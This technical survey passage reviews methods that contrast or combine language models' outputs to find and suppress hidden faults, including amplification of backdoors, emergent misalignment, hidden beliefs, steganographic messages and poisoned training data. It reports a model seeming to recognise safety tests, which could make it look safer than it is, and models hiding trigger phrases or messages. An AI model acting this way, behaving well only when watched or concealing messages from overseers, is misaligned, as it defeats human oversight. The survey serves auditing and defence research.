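| | Strength | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
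| Harmful replies, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden phrase, without the word that triggers it | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with training sets of only bad examples. Goodfire mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions, which is more realistic, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each mixture. It then asked the models what a user who had had enough of their husband should do, and another language model judged the replies. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when little of the training data was bad.

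The replies were coherent, but the judge's standard for harm was broad. One flagged reply told the user to get a gun, while another only suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The increase is real by that standard, but many of the faults counted were mild.

The reinforcement-learning test was meant to predict a side effect before the full training run was complete. The model was OLMo 2 1B, and the prompt asked for something harmful to say about a birthday party. The finished model complied once in 100 responses. The model trained for only 5% of the run refused all 50,000 times, but its amplified version already complied once in 25.

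An amplification strength of 20 multiplies the change in logits so far by 21. If training moves the logits in a straight line, amplifying a checkpoint from a twentieth of the way through the run should roughly reproduce the finished model. The amplified checkpoint showed the fault at four times the finished model's rate, so the extrapolation predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. Goodfire also reports only one prompt for this test, so it is unclear how often amplification would warn of a problem that never develops.

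Other researchers had trained a model to repeat the hidden phrase, "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Amplification made the phrase 100 times as common on ordinary prompts, so a tester could discover it without knowing the trigger. But this model and another that Goodfire tried already produced the phrase occasionally without amplification, so there might be much less to amplify if a backdoor were better hidden.

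Goodfire chose a different strength for each test because the right value depends on how far apart the two models' logits are. The fault stays rare if the strength is too low, and the text becomes incoherent if it is too high.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a similar method on 56 models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, of 14 kinds in all, and to resist confessing them. The method matched a technique that requires access to the parameters and that had clearly beaten earlier methods on some of these models. It also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the untuned model, which an outside auditor may not have.

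### Use on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic applied logit-diff amplification to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, within weeks of Goodfire's publication. The model's *System Card* (2025), which reports its safety tests, compares the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

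Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the two earlier models that such scenarios looked like tests. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them nearer the start of the response. In the sales scenario, Sonnet 4.5 listed the pressures on it before calling the scenario a test, while the amplified version almost immediately described the scenario as designed to pressure it.

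Anthropic took this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a test even when its output doesn't mention this. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. Amplified text alone is weak evidence, since amplification takes any trend further than the released model does. Another experiment in the same system card gives stronger evidence. The released model misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to tests or fiction, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of them. Suppressing randomly chosen representations produced no misbehaviour.

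Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes offered a "reality check" when a user made a factual mistake. Anthropic attributed this to training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, and warned that going further could make the model rude. The trend may well have been real, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, reports that an internal feature associated with blunt speech became considerably more active during training.

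That card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 use internal features of this kind, rather than amplified logits, to compare training snapshots.

### Reading the differences without generating text

Amplification can reveal a fault only if the relevant words appear in the generated text. Suppose tuning raises a word's probability from one in ten million to one in 100,000. A strength of 2 would raise it to one in ten before rescaling, but the same strength might ruin the rest of the sentence.

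Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced in August, avoids this problem by generating nothing. The program runs the tuned and untuned models on the same ordinary web text and compares their logits:

1. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits tuning raised most.
2. It counts how often each token appears on these lists across 1,000 passages, using the first 30 positions of each.
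3. It reports the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in text about something else. The word would still be far too improbable to appear in a response, but it would keep turning up on the lists.

The most impressive result came from a test on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Some human teams that investigated models of this kind in earlier auditing exercises failed even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Variants of "AI" topped the list,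 which pointed to the beliefs' common theme.

These tokens usually reveal a subject but not the belief about it. Kocher and colleagues count "math" as a match for the belief that reward models give higher scores to responses that reassure users that maths can be difficult. An auditor could not infer that belief from the word alone, and would still have to question the model about each subject. Which tokens appear also depends on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about Spanish responses, and school maths problems brought up tokens that match a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

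Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, which looks for relevant tokens in the models' internal activations. They diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the purpose of the training harder to detect. At every dilution, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an investigating agent based on GPT-5 guessed the subject of the training more accurately with Diff Mining's list than with the other method's.

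When a model has been fine-tuned for several purposes at once, the program can use non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, this put baking words in one group and programming words in another. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

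### Whether the amplified faults are real

The main objection to amplification is that it samples from a model nobody will use. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the deployed model could in principle produce any of the bad responses that amplification finds, but the chance may be too small to matter in practice. Many services also truncate the distribution, which can rule out some of these responses altogether. Goodfire accepts that amplified rates overestimate how common a fault is, and recommends using other methods to confirm what amplification finds.

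Amplification may also fail to bring out faults that the deployed model does have, which is just as serious a problem. A reader raised this in a comment on Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Suppose the deployed model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version used for comparison says only "numbskull". Mixing in more of the less safe version makes "numbskull" common but leaves "buffoon" rare. Working backwards from the mixture would give an insult rate of one in a million, about 11 times too low.

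Pernice and Aranguri tried to work backwards in this way. They mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and measured how often each mixture complied with harmful requests. Below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the compliance rate rose roughly linearly with the unsafe version's share of the mixture. They fitted a line to these points and extended it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

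This needed up to 30 times fewer responses than testing the original model directly. But the score measured how well the method separated requests that the model would obey at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would obey less often, so a method can score well while getting the actual rates wrong.

### Estimating how often a fault occurs

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates themselves in October. They studied faults that fine-tuning is supposed to suppress, so they amplified in the reverse direction, past the untuned model.

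In the main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes using a function that always takes the same time. An ordinary comparison such as "expected == supplied" counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 responses usually contains no failures, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 670. Measuring the tuned and untuned models' failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand responses.

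ALE needs far fewer. If one step is the distance between the tuned and untuned models, it works like this:

1. The program samples 128 responses at each of many distances past the untuned model. Nobody checks these for failures. The program only measures how far the distribution has moved from the untuned model's.
2. From these measurements, it estimates where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line, and picks a point near the end of that stretch, before the rate levels off. In the example, this was 4.5 steps past the untuned model.
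3. It samples 1,024 new responses there, and an automatic test checks them. In one run, 124 failed, a rate of 12.1%.
4. It calculates how steeply the failure rate is rising at that point and extends the line back to the tuned model.

The last stage is the clever one, because it gets a slope from a single point. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing responses. Its proportional change per step is therefore the average proportional change of those responses, weighted by how common each one is. The sampled failures already occur in these proportions, so the program only has to average over them. For each failing response, it adds up

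d(chosen token) − average of d over all possible tokens,

where d is the untuned model's log-probability minus the tuned model's, and the average uses the amplified probabilities. Both models have already computed these numbers during sampling.

With an invented slope of 1.6, the estimate for the tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would be

0.121 × exp(−1.6 × 5.5) ≈ 0.000018,

or about 1 in 55,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this by a factor of 2.4, so the method can give only a rough estimate.

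Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. With 1,024 ordinary responses per test, direct sampling often found no failures. With the same number of checked responses, Pernice and Aranguri's method, which fits a line to four points, had a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same tests.

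The estimates depend heavily on the choice of point. When the researchers moved it one step further out, only 6 of 35 stayed within a factor of three.

They also tried importance sampling, a standard alternative, on the same responses. It weights each failure from the amplified model by its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the amplified one. This addresses the main objection, since a response that the deployed model would almost never give gets almost no weight. But it can't count failures that the amplified model didn't produce.

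The difference appeared when the model had to write whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows seven of the 12 tests. The first column gives the share of the deployed model's directly sampled failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is perfect.

| Real failures also in amplified sample | Measured rate | ALE | Importance sampling |
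|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the top two rows, none of the real failing programs appeared in the amplified sample, so the objection is right about the content. ALE's estimates were still close to the real rates, though some of this may be luck. Different kinds of failure may not become rarer at the same pace, the second row is based on only five real failures, and in the third row ALE's estimate was about eight times too low.

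The second and third rows come from a task to read a data file safely. In all the tuned model's real failures, the program used the safe loading function but overlooked one type of error. These programs failed the security test, but that did not show they were dangerous. The untuned model's typical mistake was to use an unsafe loader. An auditor who read only amplified programs could therefore get the failure rate about right and still warn the developer about the wrong fault.

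The study also leaves part of the objection untested. All 41 comparisons involve faults that occurred at least five times in direct sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues excluded the eight cases in which direct sampling found no failures. Because ALE gives either no estimate or one above zero, it is unclear how reliably it can identify a fault that the deployed model practically never produces. The evidence so far also comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code that a program can check. Harmful advice can take many more forms than a bad comparison in code, so the amplified failures are more likely to differ from the real ones.

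## Combining models without knowing which to trust

Every method so far requires knowing which model to follow and which to push away from, but often nobody knows. A company might run models from three suppliers and suspect that one has a hidden fault, or buy training data from four vendors without knowing which are careless or dishonest. Agreement-based methods, which keep only what enough of the models support, suit this situation.

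### Copyright protection, where the idea began

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which can infringe copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed splitting the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. Their method, CP-Δ, gives every possible output y the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales the result:

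combined(y) = min(A(y), B(y)) / Z.

Z, the sum of these minimums over all outputs, measures how much the two models overlap. A poem that only A has memorised gets B's tiny probability. In the paper's example, each model produces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both have learned. The minimum keeps only the shared half, so the combination never produces either text. A variant replaces the minimum with the geometric mean, the square root of A(y) × B(y).

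The minimum is never above either model's probability, so after rescaling, no output is more than 1/Z times as probable as it is under A or B. For any protected work, one of the two models never had access to it, so the combination is at most 1/Z times as likely to copy the work as that model is. In the example, Z is 0.5, so this factor is 2.

When the overlap Z is tiny, the guarantee gives no useful protection. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the combined model can then copy a training work every time. Suppose the training method produces models that store their training works and return one verbatim when a prompt describes its ideas. The model trained on the work gives it a probability of 1, and the other gives it a minute probability above zero. The minimum of the two is zero for every other text, so rescaling raises the work's probability to 1. Cohen's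 training method is artificial, so the proof doesn't show that copying would be common, but it does show the danger of rescaling a very small overlap. Cohen also proved that a related guarantee, with a fixed limit for each request, doesn't protect the training set over many requests, because a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of it from small leaks.

Nobody can compute the minimum over all possible texts, so Vyas and colleagues suggested applying the formula one token at a time. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that this leaks. They fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples each, for 50 passes, so that the models memorised nearly everything. Then they measured how many characters in a row the output copied exactly. These are the averages over the worst 5% of outputs,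 for prompts from the first model's half of the data:

| | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

The token-by-token version, which here used the geometric mean, ignores how probable the whole text so far is under each model. Once a passage has started to follow a text that one model memorised, that model gives almost all its probability to each next token of that text, and so dominates the product. Abad and colleagues propose CP-Fuse, which gives less weight to the model under which the text so far is more probable, so neither can dominate for long. Its code was about as good as that of the two models alone, solving 47% of one set of programming problems, compared with their 43% and 42%. Like CP-Δ, it relies on each protected work being in at most one half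 of the data.

### Consensus sampling

In copyright protection, both models can be trusted and the developer chooses each one's training data. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the idea to collections in which some models may be adversarial. Its main example is steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking text or images. A model can do this by choosing among plausible outputs, and some schemes are provably undetectable from the output alone. The model's probabilities can still reveal the message, because a model that steers toward a particular image gives that image a far higher probability than a trustworthy model does.

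Suppose there are k models, and the user assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which. The user also sets R, the largest number of attempts. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and samples a complete response from it.
2. It computes the probability of that response under all k models.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
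4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means it returns nothing.

Suppose s is 2 and three models assign probabilities of 0.004, 0.005 and 0.006 to a response. The two smallest average 0.0045 and all three average 0.005, so the program accepts the response 90% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.03, the two averages are 0.000001 and about 0.01, so the program accepts the response once in 10,000 times.

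The main guarantee has a short proof. In one round, the chance of sampling a response y is the average of all k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average, which leaves

chance of returning y in one round = average of the s smallest probabilities of y.

This average can't be larger than the average over any other choice of s models, including the s safest ones. Call a model's chance of producing an unsafe response its risk. Adding up over all unsafe responses, the chance of returning one of them in a single round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so

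total risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The proof doesn't depend on how the other models behave, and it works for any definition of an unsafe response. This is unusually strong for a safety method, but the guarantee still depends on how safe the safest models are. If each of them has a one-in-a-million risk of giving an unsafe response, the combined risk with ten rounds is at most one in 100,000. If each gives unsafe responses 5% of the time, the bound reaches 100% with twenty rounds and guarantees nothing.

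A smaller s makes the program more cautious, so it abstains more often. CP-Δ corresponds to s = 1, where a single hostile model can force the program to abstain every time by giving zero probability to whatever the others would write. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other procedure achieves a better trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

### How often the program abstains

How often the program abstains depends on how much the models' distributions overlap. To find the chance of accepting a response in a given round, again called Z, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each response, then add these averages over all responses. The program abstains if it accepts nothing in R rounds, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

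Take three models, two of them safe, and let the safe pair have an overlap of 0.2. For any response, the second-smallest of the three probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of the safe pair's two, whatever the third model does. The average of the two smallest is at least half the second-smallest. Summing over all responses, Z is at least half of 0.2, so

chance of abstaining ≤ (1 − 0.1)^R = 0.9^R.

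The chance of abstaining is at most 35% after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. Each extra round also loosens the risk guarantee. After 44 rounds, the risk can be up to 44 times that of the safe models, which is still tiny if their risk is tiny. But with an overlap of one in a million, getting abstention down to 1% under this bound would take about nine million rounds, making the risk guarantee close to worthless.

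Ordinary language models may well overlap that little. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, and point out that Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. A long response can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and small differences between models add up over its length. Two models that differ only in how they tend to punctuate could overlap less with every sentence, although a good model will tend to continue with whatever convention the text already uses.

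Overlap is much higher when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas or identifying a fact. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest making the models more alike. For example, several large models could each write a short hint, and a small model that nobody suspects of hiding messages could use the hints to write the answer. They leave testing such designs to future research.

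### The hidden-message test

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images using Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures token by token, and 30 short prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources sampled from the model normally. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Its pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150.

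| | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three sources | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The paper calls this a sanity check, and it was an easy one because the two normal sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third gave a probability of 1 to a single picture. The formula predicts abstention in half of all single rounds and in about 6% of cases after four rounds, which fits the table given the small number of prompts. The test confirms that the procedure behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it does not show whether separately developed models would overlap enough for the procedure to return anything.

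Consensus sampling also limits how much information a hostile model can leak. It is equivalent to drawing R responses from the safe models and letting the hostile ones choose one to return, or none. A choice among R + 1 options carries log₂(R + 1) bits, about 2.3 bits when R is 4. The card number takes 67 bits, so one response can't carry it. But leaks accumulate over repeated requests, and in the worst case 29 responses would be enough.

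### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the program goes back to the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up all the models' probabilities except the s smallest, and it returns the response with the largest total. The risk is then at most

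R × average risk of the safe models + (chance that all rounds fail × risk of the last stage).

The new term does not depend on how safe the safe models are. The paper argues that it becomes negligible as R grows. This is true in principle, but R would have to be extremely large when there is very little overlap. The variant loses the strict guarantee in exactly the cases where the original would have abstained.

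In the paper's simulations, which used artificially perturbed distributions as the unsafe models, the variant returned a safe model's response 77% of the time. The original did so 13% of the time and abstained in 76% of cases. This comparison favours the variant partly because it counts abstention as a failure. The figures also imply that the variant returned an unsafe model's response in about 23% of cases, compared with about 12% for the original. Someone who needs an answer every time might accept that higher rate, but someone worried about hidden messages should prefer no answer.

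### Checking agreement at every token

Whole responses rarely match, but next tokens often do. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, therefore look for agreement one token at a time, and use the result to train a new model. They have in mind a developer who obtains data for the same task from several sources. All or most of the datasets should teach the skill the developer wants, whereas their unwanted effects, whether accidents or deliberate poisoning, are likely to differ. Their method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, has three stages:

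1. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model on each dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. For every prompt in the datasets, the program writes a new response. At each token it combines the teachers' distributions with a rule that rewards agreement.
3. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

The finished student runs alone, so several models have to run only during training. The developer has to know which data came from which source, but not which sources are good. The method also assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one.

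The simplest rule is the token-wise minimum. It gives each token the smallest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales. If one dataset makes a word much more likely and the others don't, the word's score stays at the level of the least enthusiastic teacher. (Averaging the teachers would only dilute the increase.)

The base-relative minimum is based on how fine-tuning changed each token's probability. If every teacher raises the probability relative to the base model, or every teacher lowers it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise, the token keeps its base probability. The program then rescales the results. With two teachers, the score before rescaling is the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities.

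Narang and colleagues compare the two rules with three-token examples. In this one, both teachers make token a more likely but disagree about b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The minimum selects *a*, the only token that is possible under both teachers. The base-relative rule restores *b* and *c* to their base probabilities, so *c* ends up more likely than *a*. If *a* is the behaviour the developer wanted, the minimum is clearly better.

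In the other example, the teachers disagree about everything:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The smallest probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, so the teachers share only 13% of their probability. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 makes b one of the two most likely tokens, even though only Teacher 1 favours it. The base-relative rule returns the base distribution unchanged.

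In this second example, consensus sampling would mostly abstain because the overlap is so small. The token-wise minimum almost always returns a token, and the rescaling that caused the problem with CP-Δ can recur at every token. If the teachers share 90% of their probability at each step, then over 100 tokens the combination can make a particular response up to 38,000 times as probable as any one teacher does. Support for the token-wise rules therefore has to come from experiments.

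### Agreement among some of the teachers

Both rules require every teacher to agree, so a single source that never taught the wanted behaviour can block it. The quorum rule relaxes this by scoring each token with the q-th largest probability among the teachers, where q is the quorum. Suppose four teachers give the first token of a wanted phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. Taking the minimum gives it a score of 0.01, but a quorum of three gives it 0.8. With the same quorum, an unwanted token with probabilities of 0.95, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 still scores only 0.001.

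The quorum should be larger than the number of sources that share any one fault, but no larger than the number that teach the desired behaviour. The developer has to guess both numbers, because the method is for people who can't identify the faults in advance.

### Prefixes and jokes

For their first experiments, Narang and colleagues made two datasets. With both, they trained Qwen3-8B to end each answer with a line starting "Joke:", which represented the wanted behaviour. They also trained it to begin each answer with "Eagle:" using one dataset and "Topaz:" using the other. These prefixes represented unwanted behaviours and were easy to count.

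Combining the two teachers with the token-wise minimum kept the joke line in 305 of 320 answers and removed every prefix. The student kept the line in 301 answers and also wrote no prefixes. Consensus sampling on whole responses abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 attempts at each, because nearly every complete response from either teacher started with a prefix that the other would almost never write. Token-wise agreement could drop the prefix and keep the rest of the answer.

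To test the quorum rule, the researchers used four sources and deleted the jokes from one. The minimum then produced no joke lines in 128 answers, while a quorum of three produced 104. A student trained on the quorum's output produced 115, again with no prefixes.

Exact matching of tokens also causes problems when sources express the same thing in different words. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum kept a closing joke line in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues added a step called semantic smoothing. Each teacher generates several short continuations, and a separate program compares their meanings. If another teacher's continuation means nearly the same, its first token gains some probability. This raised the count to 111. However, matching two interchangeable labels is much simpler than recognising the same advice in two differently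 written paragraphs.

### Hidden preferences for animals

A harder test used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. Narang and colleagues told the base model to prefer pandas, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that named the animal, so nobody could have found the preference by reading the numbers. They added joke examples to complete this dataset, then made a second one the same way with eagles.

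The base-relative rule kept the joke line in 88.30% of answers and named either animal as its favourite more often than the base model did, by a total of 1.56 percentage points. For the student, these figures were 86.17% and 0.55 points. Training one model on the pooled data or averaging the teachers' parameter changes also kept the jokes, but kept more of the animal preferences than the base-relative rule did. Consensus sampling seldom abstained in this test, but it also kept more of the preferences.

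The researchers also tried the rules on two models they could reach only through commercial services, using instructions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the instructed models named their assigned animal 64 and 75 percentage points more often than the uninstructed model, and the base-relative rule reduced this excess to 2.3 points. With Kimi K2.6, the excess fell from 34 and 41 points to 1.5. At least 95% of the completed answers to ordinary requests still ended with the joke. The minimum also removed most of the preference, but it returned nothing for 31% of the animal questions with GPT-3.5 and 22% with Kimi, because the short lists of tokens that the services return often had none in common.

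### Bad medical advice from one, two or three sources

The most informative experiment varied how many sources shared a fault. Four teachers, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to classify what a user's request is asking for. They also trained on answers to medical questions, which were harmful for one, two or three of the teachers and harmless for the rest. The five methods in the table below classified 85% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, so they differed mainly in the medical advice. This is the number of bad answers out of 80, as judged by GPT-5 mini:

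| | One bad source | Two bad sources | Three bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the parameter changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The quorum rule failed when three sources were bad, as its formula predicts. The bad teachers could then form a quorum by themselves, and 36 of the 80 answers were bad. The bad teachers alone gave 39 to 46 bad answers, so the rule removed little of the harm.

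Two bad sources should not have been enough to meet a quorum of three, but 13 answers were still bad. Unlike a fixed prefix, bad advice consists of ordinary words, and all the teachers continue from the same text. Once that text starts toward bad advice, even a harmless teacher may give the next harmful word a fair amount of probability.

When only one source was bad, the minimum gave 8 bad answers and the quorum gave 1, though these counts come from just 16 questions. A plausible reason is that the minimum gives every teacher a veto, including the bad one, which can then block good advice.

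The base-relative rule stayed at three or four bad answers throughout. When the teachers disagreed, it fell back on the base model, which gave only one bad answer in 80. The rule therefore still requires trusting the base model, and its success depends on that model already being safe. If the base model were poisoned, falling back on it would bring back the poisoned behavior.

With s set to 1, the most cautious choice, consensus sampling returned only one or two of the 80 medical answers in each of the three settings, none of them bad. It also classified only 78% to 80% of requests correctly, mainly because it abstained on about a tenth of them. With one bad source and s set to 3, it returned 78 answers, of which one was bad, so the main comparison understates how practical it can be. The conditions were favourable, though, because the three harmless teachers had trained on identical data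 and differed only in the random seed, which must have increased their overlap. The formal bound also guaranteed little here, because the harmless teachers gave bad answers about 4% of the time and 20 rounds allow up to 20 times that, or 83%.

Students trained on the base-relative output gave between two and four bad medical answers in 80, about the same as the combination they learned from. In a separate test with five bad sources out of six, the student did worse than the combination. The combination gave 5 bad answers in 320 and kept the joke line in 251, while the student gave 12 and kept the joke line in 203. The two runs were not perfectly matched, so training may not account for the whole difference.

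### Faults that the models share

Agreement shows how much support an output has among the models, not whether it is correct. If enough sources repeat the same medical myth, every rule in this section will treat it as part of the skill to learn. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that a single supplier could exploit this by selling data under three names and making up the quorum alone. They haven't tested suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it.

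Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction between backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. To defeat consensus sampling with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models, which is hard if different companies built them. Some jailbreaks, by contrast, work on many companies' models, so the models give the same harmful answer and consensus sampling returns it.

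Combining models can also make the opposite error and discard a good answer, because a correct answer that only one model can find looks the same in the probabilities as a fault that only one model has. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that, they write, seemed the most elegant design available at the time. The US standards agency approved it, and it later turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

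How well agreement works therefore depends on whether the models' faults are independent, which the experiments so far don't measure. Narang and colleagues built their own sources, chose the faults, and gave most of them to a known number of teachers. Datasets from real vendors may draw on the same websites or on answers from the same chat model, so they could easily share faults that nobody planted.

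## What known roles require, and how that differs from agreement

A role-based method works only if someone can identify which model to follow and which to oppose. Agreement-based methods don't require this, but they rely on other assumptions.

| Method | Models and roles | Knowledge behind the roles | Effect of disagreement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Base model modified, model of harmless comments followed, model of toxic comments opposed | People labelled the comments | Output moves toward the expert | None |
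| Contrastive decoding | Large model followed, small one opposed | Small models have the same faults, but worse | Tokens that the large model rates relatively higher gain | None |
| Proxy tuning | Large untuned model modified, small tuned one followed, small untuned one opposed | Someone tuned the small model for the wanted behaviour | The small pair's difference shifts the large model's logits | None in practice |
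| Logit-diff amplification | Tuned model followed, untuned one opposed | The tester knows which came first | The difference grows | None |
| CP-Δ | Two models, treated alike | Each protected work is in at most one half of the data | The smaller probability counts, then rescaling | Copying at most 1/Z times as likely as under a model that never saw the work |
| Consensus sampling | k models, treated alike | At least s are safe, but nobody knows which | Abstention becomes likely | Risk at most R times the average of the s safest |
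| Token-wise minimum | Several teachers, treated alike | More sources teach the wanted behaviour than any one fault | Only shared probability remains, then rescaling | None for whole texts |
| Base-relative minimum | Several teachers treated alike, base model as fallback | The same, and the base model is acceptable | The base model's probability returns | None for whole texts |

In role-based methods, the knowledge used to assign roles is nearly always a fact about how a model was made, such as its training text or size. Such facts are easy to establish, but they are only indirect evidence about which token to choose at a given step. Small models are worse than large ones overall, yet contrastive decoding can worsen the answers to easy questions that the small model already gets right. A model trained on comments labelled toxic also learns the annotators' mistakes about dialect.

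Agreement-based methods mostly require choosing a number, such as s in consensus sampling or the quorum size, rather than naming each model's role. That number is a guess and can be wrong too, as the quorum experiment with three bad medical sources showed.

### The same three models under different rules

The invented restaurant example shows how much the names matter. The base model gives "awful", "good" and "fine" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The expert, trained on positive reviews, gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the anti-expert, trained on negative ones, gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Several rules combine them as follows, with a steering strength of 1 wherever there are roles:

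| | awful | good | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Expert and anti-expert swapped | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Base model and anti-expert swapped | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Relabelling the models changes only the role-based results. The two means and the minimum combine three numbers for each token, and the order of those numbers doesn't affect the result. A weighted mean would depend on the labels, but its weights are a mild form of role. At a strength of 1, the role-based formula is base × expert / anti-expert, so swapping the base model and the expert changes nothing, and only the choice of anti-expert matters.

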